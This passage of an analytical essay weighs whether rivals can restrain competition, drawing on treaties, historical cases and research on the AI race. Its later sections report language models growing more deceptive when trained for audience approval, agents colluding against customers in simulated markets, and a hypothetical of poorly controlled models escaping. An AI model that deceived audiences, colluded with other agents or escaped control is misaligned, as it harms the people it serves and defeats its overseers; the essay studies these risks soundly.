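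### Technology for keeping promises

Better technology might weaken both obstacles. At present, a country that wants to prove it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack might have to reveal enough about its weapons to put them in danger. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and Assadi thinks something similar could one day help in such cases. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could let leaders show how determined they are. But technology might help liars as much as it helps honest people, and Assadi thinks nobody can be confident which group will gain more.

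For the problem of commitment, Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and his colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty put large sums in escrow and lose the money if they break the rules. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a power gains 2 in the year it cheats. Any deposit above 2 removes the temptation if inspectors always catch cheating, but the deposit has to be above 20 if they catch only one violation in ten. Both sides also have to trust whoever holds the money. Cryptographic escrow could remove the need for a trusted holder, although so far it has mostly been used by ransomware gangs and other criminals. No deposit will deter a power that expects cheating to give it control of everything, because it would expect to get the deposit back too.

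Bostrom and Shulman have suggested a more ambitious method, in which rivals build robots together to enforce their agreement. Assadi calls these robots "treaty bots." Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden anything in the design, which may be very difficult.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest tested a similar problem. The annual contest challenged programmers to hide a malicious function in innocent-looking code, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, helped to set that year's task. In the scenario, two countries have agreed to inspect each other's warheads as they dismantle them. Because the measurements are secret, a program compares each object with a trusted sample and reports only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a program that looked honest but would accept fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

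According to NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, Linus Åkesson won with a program that changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Assadi adds, citing the researcher Lennart Heim, that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about code. Even then, one side could misunderstand what the proofs had established. The contest shows that jointly written software can hide a cheat, but not how often a cheat would get past a rival's best engineers if they had months to look for it.

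### People who are not completely selfish

So far we have assumed that each side cares only about itself. Critics of Alexander object that real people aren't this selfish, and that many of his traps would disappear if people were only 95% selfish. Whether they are right depends on the numbers.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before any losses from pollution. Each farm that does not filter its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other owners a total of $999. If he values a dollar of theirs at 5 cents, he counts this harm as about $50 and still switches the filter off. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents to leave it on, though 5 cents would be enough on a lake with ten thousand farms.

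A little unselfishness therefore matters most when one decision harms a very large number of people, as a reckless decision about AI might. But even a very unselfish developer might go ahead if they believe a rival will take the same risk anyway, because holding back would then protect nobody.

Even entirely selfish owners can also solve the problem by signing a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Nobody loses by signing if the others refuse, and if everyone signs, each farm earns $700 a month instead of nothing. One stubborn owner might still demand a payment for his signature, and a court has to punish anyone who breaks the contract later. Countries can use a similar condition on signatures, because a treaty can wait for a certain number of members before it takes effect, but they have no court that all of them must obey.

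Greater wealth might also make rivals easier to satisfy. Assadi presents an argument from the researcher Ben Garfinkel that people who are already rich gain less from taking what their neighbours have. Suppose that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Two rivals each own half the world, and one of them can gamble on a war that will leave it either with everything or with just enough to survive. If the whole world is worth ten times that minimum, the gamble makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 70%. If the world is worth a thousand times the minimum, the chance must be above 90%. As Assadi points out, this depends on how people today value wealth, which could change.

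Rivals might come to want the same things, too. Assadi suggests that many political disagreements may be about what works, so better social science could bring people closer. Their moral views might also converge as they thought more carefully. Either change would make agreements easier, but he does not claim that either is likely.

### Checking an agreement on AI

An agreement to limit AI has to limit something inspectors can observe. Computing power is the obvious choice, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factories, look for data centres by their electricity use, and protect employees who reported violations. Together, these methods would have a reasonable chance of exposing a very large secret project.

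They would be much less useful for finding out what a known data centre was doing. Its owner would not want to reveal trade or military secrets, and a monitoring device that reported only "allowed" or "not allowed" would raise the same suspicions as the warhead program. Copies of a finished model would be even harder to find, because a model is a set of files that someone can store almost anywhere.

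Inspectors would also learn less from counting chips each year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has been falling by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a forbidden model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. Far more countries and companies could afford that many, and the project would be easier to hide. The agreement would then face Mawelle's problem, because the powers that signed it would no longer be the only ones able to build the model. The agreement could also restrict research into more efficient training, but inspectors couldn't monitor ideas by counting them, as they can with chips.

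In the formula for the two powers, the chance of noticing a violation is therefore likely to fall over time. The chance that a year of cheating wins everything may rise if AI begins to speed up its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. At that speed, a power that cheated could make ten years' progress between annual inspections.

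This is a good argument for negotiating early. The paper lists deals to share power after advanced AI arrives among the measures that will be feasible only if people work on them beforehand. While two countries have equal chances of winning the race, each has reason to accept half of the benefits, but a country that expects to win within months has much less reason to share them.

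## What history shows about competition and restraint

Negotiating early is good advice only if rivals sometimes keep their bargains. Pessimists point to the spread of farming, which nobody could stop, while optimists point to treaties on ozone and on nuclear and biological weapons. We can compare these cases by how large an advantage people gave up, how many had to agree, whether anyone could detect cheating, and how long the restraint lasted.

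### Farming

Farming supports the pessimists only if it left people worse off and spread anyway because farmers outcompeted foragers. Most evidence about health comes from skeletons, since children who are hungry or often ill grow into shorter adults. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses, covering populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In South Asia, men became about 9 cm shorter, according to an estimate in *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes such declines to a greater risk of famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements.

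In Europe height is harder to interpret, because many early farmers descended from migrants from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, who carried different genes. To account for this, Stephanie Marciniak and her colleagues (2022) compared the bones of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to earlier foragers, the first farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than expected from their genes. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes gradual improvement over the course of 6,000 years, based on 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe.

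Early farmers were often less healthy than foragers, but not everywhere. In some regions, height stayed the same or rose after people took up farming. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* points to a growing body of research that finds smaller differences than expected between foragers and farmers in size, diet and infectious disease. Early farmers also had weaker bones, but *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* notes that weaker bones need not break more often if they still have strength to spare.

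Farming reached Greece before 6500 BC and Britain around 4000 BC, spreading at an average of roughly one kilometre a year. Ancient DNA indicates that in much of Europe it spread mainly because farmers moved, and that in Britain the earlier foragers left few descendants. The farmers' greater numbers probably mattered a great deal. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 5,000 farmers. A group of 50 farmers that grows by 1% a year would reach 5,000 in about 460 years, which is 50 times the number of foragers the valley could feed.

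Assadi calls competition between communities "at least a plausible interpretation" of the genetic evidence. Some foragers may simply have preferred farming, perhaps because they could store grain. Both explanations could be true, since a family could gain by planting crops even if planting eventually left everyone worse off. Foragers could also hold out for a long time where the land suited them. Farmers had settled in northern Germany by about 5400 BC, yet the people of Denmark, who had rich fishing grounds, kept foraging for well over a thousand years.

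Nobody could have organised a general refusal to farm. Every band on a continent would have had to agree, and their descendants would have had to keep the agreement for thousands of years, without writing and without knowing what people a few valleys away were doing. Farming is therefore good evidence that a large and lasting advantage wins when people cannot coordinate. Assadi himself warns against extrapolating from it to a world where people can coordinate.

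### The ozone layer

The optimists' best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the agreement on ozone-destroying chemicals that even Kaczynski counts as a success. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, it has 198 parties and has phased out 99% of these substances. Richer countries had paid nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023 to help poorer ones comply. If countries keep complying, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 across most of the rest of the world.

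The ozone hole over Antarctica still varies in size from year to year. It was small in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong polar winds. The level of ozone-depleting chemicals is a better guide to whether the treaty is working. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that this level has fallen over Antarctica by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

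The countries that mattered most had little to lose by agreeing. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) points out that cutting these chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. The American government estimated that doing so would cost around $21 billion and bring more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. A country in that position is not in a multipolar trap, because restraint is its best move whatever the others do.

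Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had much less effect. The United States expected to gain far less from it, and no country could solve the problem alone. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so even if American and Chinese emissions had stopped, the problem would have remained.

Countries also had a reason to join the treaty, because its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Violations are hard to hide, because the gases mix into air that scientists sample all over the world. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply.

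The negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Inspectors could not have caught this mistake, because it broke no rule. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the leakage at about 3.6%, seven times as much, and find that production has risen. They estimate that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Such a delay would matter, but it is modest, and countries can still close the loophole.

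### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because each side fears that the other could use an advantage to destroy it. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them within about a decade.

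The reduction in warheads is a smaller sacrifice than it looks. If a surprise attack would destroy 90% of a country's arsenal, a country with 10,000 warheads would have 1,000 left to retaliate with, and one with 2,000 would have 200, which is still enough to ruin any enemy. Two governments could therefore dismantle most of their warheads and still deter an attack, and satellites and inspections let each check most of what the other did.

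States that decided not to build a bomb at all may have given up much more. Many of them had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, but some did not. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so it is unclear how much protection it lost. But SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that some world leaders now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

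The agreements that limited the largest nuclear arsenals have run out. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). China has 620 warheads, far fewer than either of the others, but its stockpile is growing (Choi, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, 2026, citing SIPRI). A bargain between two powers is less attractive to both when a third is free to expand, much as new nets spoiled the rotation at Mawelle.

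SIPRI expects the world's total number of nuclear warheads to start rising after a long fall, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war and promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

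Negotiated limits restrained the world's two strongest rivals for roughly half a century. This is strong evidence against Kaczynski's claim that great powers can't restrain their competition, but weaker evidence that restraint can last forever.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought germs were slow, unpredictable weapons that a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed. Germ weapons were also cheap, so developing them further would mainly have helped poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, extended the ban to every country that joined, and nearly all have.

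The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the programme, but Russia admitted to it only in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

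If cheating is never caught, even a patient selfish power will keep an agreement only if it would gain nothing by cheating. American leaders thought they had nothing to gain from biological weapons, but Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. The Soviet Union hid an enormous violation of the ban for well over a decade, which is alarming for anyone who hopes to limit a technology that fits inside ordinary-looking laboratories. Yet it gained no visible advantage over the countries that kept their word. Restraint was not a competitive disadvantage here, probably because the weapons were as unhelpful as Nixon's advisers had thought.

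### Cloning and edited embryos

Societies have also held back from technologies that some transhumanists would welcome. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult sheep. Dozens of countries then banned reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, although many countries voted against it. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned child.

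People gave up very little by not cloning themselves. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. Parents who tried cloning would risk many miscarriages and sick infants, and a country full of clones would gain no obvious edge over its neighbours.

Heritable genome editing could eventually be more useful. It changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had safer ways to keep him from passing it on. He Jiankui tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, but the edits did not match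 the natural mutation known to give protection, and nobody could be sure they would work. A third edited child was born later. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

The case shows how easily a small team can break such a rule. Other scientists learned about the twins because a journalist found records of the trial and He Jiankui wanted recognition for it. A clinic that wanted to keep such work secret might have succeeded. But scientists almost everywhere condemned the work, and no one else is known to have done the same.

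In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues surveyed national policies and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and no country explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress uses annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. In May 2025 three international organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

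Several companies have nevertheless started working towards gene-edited babies. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. In New York, Cathy Tie's company Origin Genomics is testing its technology on cells. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that the company hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. These companies could weaken the ban without breaking any law if they show that editing is safe, because many people give safety as their main reason for the ban.

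Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already avoid it by testing several embryos and choosing a healthy one. Editing would add more if it could change many genes at once to reduce the risk of common illnesses, which nobody can yet do safely. Even then, any competitive gain would take a long time. If a country edited a tenth of its babies from now on, and each became 10% more productive as a result, after 40 years they would make up about 4% of workers and the economy would be less than half a per cent larger. Competition between countries has therefore put almost no pressure on the ban so far.

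If governments can stop people from editing embryos, then humans have some control over which technologies spread, as transhumanists hope. But governments are using that control against a technology that many transhumanists want.

### How much people gave up

| Case | Advantage given up | Who had to agree | Could others see cheating? | How long restraint has lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
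| Farming | Large and lasting | Every band of foragers | No | Nobody could attempt it |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Small, once substitutes existed | A few large producers, then everyone | Yes, by sampling the air | Since 1987 |
| Limits on large nuclear arsenals | Small, since both sides could still retaliate | Two powers | Mostly | From 1972 to 2026, with gaps |
| Not building nuclear weapons | Large for some states | Nearly every state | Usually, in time | Since 1970, with a few exceptions |
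| Biological weapons | Small, in the American view | Nearly every state | Rarely | Since 1975, with a huge violation |
| Reproductive cloning | Almost none | Every country with the skills | Not easily | Since 1997 |
| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Every country with the skills | Not easily | One known violator |

The size of the advantage to be gained by breaking a rule explains more of this pattern than the number of countries or the quality of inspection. Cloning bans are hard to police but have held, probably because so few people want to break them. The two-power nuclear agreements had the fewest members and some of the best inspections, yet they have lapsed. The explanation also fits Ostrom's fishers at Alanya, where a man sent to a poor site gained nothing by disobeying.

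The main exception is the decision by most states not to build nuclear weapons. It has lasted more than fifty years, and some of them probably made a real sacrifice. But alliances, threats of sanctions and fear of starting a regional arms race made that sacrifice smaller than it would otherwise have been. Restraint among many rivals is clearly possible, so Kaczynski is wrong to treat it as hopeless. Yet hardly any of these cases required competitors to give up a large advantage that would have kept growing, which is what the fourth premise is about.

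The sample is also biased. People mostly negotiate treaties they expect to succeed, so famous agreements tend to be the easier ones. On the other hand, nobody keeps a list of dangerous inventions that governments or scientists quietly chose not to pursue, and some of those might have been useful to whoever built them.

### Why recent centuries may be unrepresentative

Assadi thinks deliberate choice has influenced modern history a good deal. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he notes that nuclear power is generally safer and that cheap, clean energy would help them compete. Constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries, though they aren't obviously the most competitive arrangements available. But he gives two reasons to doubt that this freedom to choose will continue.

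People today are far richer than they need to be to survive. Suppose a rule reduces everyone's income by 10%. People with 20 times what they need to live on would still have 18 times what they need, and could still act on their principles. People with only 5% more than they need would fall below subsistence, so they would have to break the rule or die. Like Bostrom and Hanson, Assadi thinks this wealth may not last, because population growth could bring incomes back down to subsistence once the economy can no longer grow faster than the population.

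His other reason is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to act on institutions. He cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if the next war will be different. Suppose a new way of running a country starts with 1% of the world's power, and the ratio of its power to everyone else's grows by 3% a year. If a new technology removes its advantage after 50 years, it will have only about 4% of the world's power. If technology doesn't change for 300 years, it will have nearly 99%. Many arrangements that look safe today may have survived only because no competitor had time to displace them.

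Both arguments are sound as warnings, but they depend on forecasts. Incomes would not fall to subsistence if people kept having few children, and coordination might prevent the fall even if they had more. No one knows when technological change will slow down, but a slowdown may not be necessary if digital minds can copy and modify themselves every day, because thousands of rounds of competition could then take place between one major change and the next.

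## What the AI race shows so far

A lead in AI can help a company get further ahead, so developers who hold back may give up a kind of advantage that few of the historical cases involved. Researchers have built theoretical models of the race and simulated parts of it with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. There is also some real conduct to examine, because the companies have rewritten their safety promises and made a few agreements with one another.

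### A race on paper

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model uses no data. Each team has a random ability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is $c-s$, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

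Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if $e$ is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. Suppose all of them choose the same $s$, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning rather than losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

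$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

The chance of disaster is therefore $1-\mu/(en)$, or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. A large $\mu$ means that ability matters much more than skipping precautions. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with the maximum enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, $\mu=1$ | 5 teams, $\mu=1$ | 2 teams, $\mu=2$ | 5 teams, $\mu=2$ |
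| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, because a team that would probably lose anyway risks little by being reckless. But five teams can be safer than two when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

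Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own strength or their rivals' progress. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an extra reason to cut corners. This complicates the use of inspectors to verify an agreement, because inspections could also show rivals how close the race is.

Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for the real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out customers, regulators and agreements, and assumes every unit of safety reduces a team's score by a full unit. If it reduced the score by only half a unit, each team in the case without information would choose twice as much safety (up to the maximum). The risk with $\mu=1$ would then fall from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. Halving the enmity has the same effect. So even in this pessimistic-looking model, the outcome depends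 on how much restraint sets a team back, which the fourth premise leaves open.

### A race that takes time

*Racing to the Precipice* models the race as a single step. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game with many rounds, designed by the researchers Domingos and Han. In each round, a company that develops safely moves forward one step, and one that develops unsafely moves one and a half. Developing unsafely also raises the company's own risk of a later setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins a large prize, or shares it if there is a tie.

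*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a version in which the prize is 100, playing safe costs 1 per round, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Two companies that always play safe tie and split the prize, getting 50 each. If one of them plays unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead and takes all 100. Assuming it would lose the prize after a setback, it gains on average from taking the risk unless a setback is more likely than not. The other company can expect nothing unless it takes risks too, which helps to explain the finding in the paper's title.

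In the single-step model, a weak team that knows its own ability takes few precautions, but this does no harm because only the winner can cause harm and the strongest team always wins. Over many rounds, however, a weak team can catch up by being reckless and put pressure on the leader to respond. A large lead therefore protects a careful developer less than it does in the single-step model.

*Humans Are More Diverse* had leading language models play the game too and found that they follow more extreme policies than people and vary less. If many companies relied on the same few models for strategic advice, they might all take the same risks at once.

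### Training for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition can make AI systems less honest without anyone intending it. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

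For each product, a language model wrote two pitches. Another model played twenty customers with different personalities, and each customer chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. They tested it on products it had not seen and had a third model check each pitch against the facts it was supposed to be based on. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

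The next table gives the second method's results. The third column is the share of contests the trained model won against the untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Job and type of deception | Model | Contests won | Deceptive messages before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
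| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception became more common in five of the six cases. The lies could be small. In a pitch for a watch case, the trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone", though neither the product description nor the untrained model's pitch named a material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

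Some of the paper's headline figures can mislead because they pair a gain from one model with a harm from the other. For example, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. Within a single model, the link between winning and lying is weaker. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products about 40% more often but hardly sold better. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

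The experiment supports a modest form of the pessimists' argument, that rewarding popularity can increase deception even when the instructions forbid it. It provides less evidence about whether deceptive models outcompete honest ones. El and Zou compare the trained models mainly with the untrained originals, so some of the change could come from the training itself rather than the audience's preferences. The audience also had no way to punish a lie, since nobody received the watch case and found that it wasn't silicone. In a real market, returned goods and bad reviews would discourage some of these claims, but they would do little to discourage false posts that readers never check.

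### Agents that share a lake

In other experiments, language-model agents share a resource that all of them can ruin. In GovSim, the best known of these, the resource is a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models keep the resource going, and most failures come from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

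A small example shows why poor reasoning could be enough. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents who take 10 tonnes each month can continue forever. If one takes 14 instead, the stock falls to 92 tonnes, then 76, then 44, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month. The greedy agent gets at most 56 tonnes, when it could have had 120 over the year by taking 10 a month, so even a selfish agent would hold back if it thought a year ahead.

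*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies agents that draw on a shared energy supply, and describes their overuse of it as self-defeating too. It cites research in which language-model agents in simulated markets learned to collude without being told to, for example by dividing customers among themselves. So agents can sometimes cooperate well with each other, but that cooperation does not necessarily extend to the customers.

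In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and can make their own laws. They write each law as a short computer program and vote on it. A law can punish overfishing, move resources from one agent to another or expel someone. In the harshest setting, the catch can't support all five. The agents readily draft laws that would save the group by removing some of its members, but almost never pass them.

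The agents' refusal to expel anyone could reflect loyalty as well as a failure to cooperate. Still, the result shows that a group can know the remedy and not adopt it, as the fishers of Mawelle found when the government forced them to accept new nets. The agents' inaction is harder to excuse than the fishers', because no outside authority could overrule them.

Small simulations like these can show that a mechanism is possible and which changes make it stronger or weaker, but not how strong it is in an industry with laws, reputations and thousands of employees. The fishery results may also become outdated as models get better at planning. Better planning would help much less in the AI race, where a developer can foresee the danger and still expect to lose by slowing down alone.

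### What companies promise to do if rivals don't

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish policies that set out the safeguards their most capable models need. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

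In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its models became too powerful for its safety measures. A 2024 revision allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was going ahead without equivalent ones and Anthropic's contribution to the danger would be small. Early in 2026, it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it would delay development mainly when it leads the race and sees a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and revised it three more times between late April and early July (Anthropic 2026).

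The argument for such clauses is that one company's caution achieves little once a rival has already created the danger. This is convincing for some risks, since a terrorist who can get help from one unprotected model hardly needs a second. But it fails where each model adds a danger of its own. If every poorly controlled model has an independent 1% chance each year of escaping and doing great damage, ten such models bring the yearly risk to nearly 10%, although each company could truthfully say that it had added only about one percentage point.

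A clause of this kind could in theory help keep rivals careful, much like the threat that restrains the two firms in the payoff table. But such a threat works only if a careless company expects to suffer when others copy it. A company that mainly wants to catch up may not care, and the clause then permits everyone else to follow the least careful developer.

These changes are some of the best evidence for the fourth premise, at least as a claim about what developers believe. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and even they decided they would lose too much by keeping a promise to stop even if competitors did not. The changes do not show how much business either company would have lost by keeping stricter rules.

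### How fast a lead disappears

How much a developer loses by stopping depends on how fast everyone else is moving. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the estimate is 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. It also reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

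As AI development accelerates, the same amount of extra safety work uses up more of a developer's lead. Suppose the lead is worth six months of progress at the old pace, and the developer spends three months on extra safety work while its rival carries on. If the rival moves at the old pace, half of the lead remains. If the rival moves at 1.4 times that pace, about 1.8 months remain, and if it has doubled its speed, the lead is gone.

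But AI can also speed up the safety work. If that work also went twice as fast, the developer would need only six weeks and would give up no more of its lead than before. AI may not help with safety as much as it helps with everything else, though. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which safety research often lacks. An experiment on a chess program produces a score, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI will stay honest once it is more capable than its overseers.

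Competition also limited what METR could publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive, and the model in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that secrecy about ability can make a race safer. But the removal leaves voters and legislators less able to judge how fast the technology is moving. Companies in a race also have a reason to interpret their own warning thresholds generously. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

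Leads can also shrink because rivals copy. American developers such as OpenAI have accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique known as distillation. A careful developer's work then contributes to its rivals' progress, and they can copy its model's abilities without copying the safeguards. A developer that shows restraint by delaying a release loses sales, but it may keep its lead for longer, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

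### The White House Accord

There is also evidence on the other side. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The exchange was friendly and useful, but neither company gave up much, since the models were already released and each company learned about flaws that its own tests might have missed.

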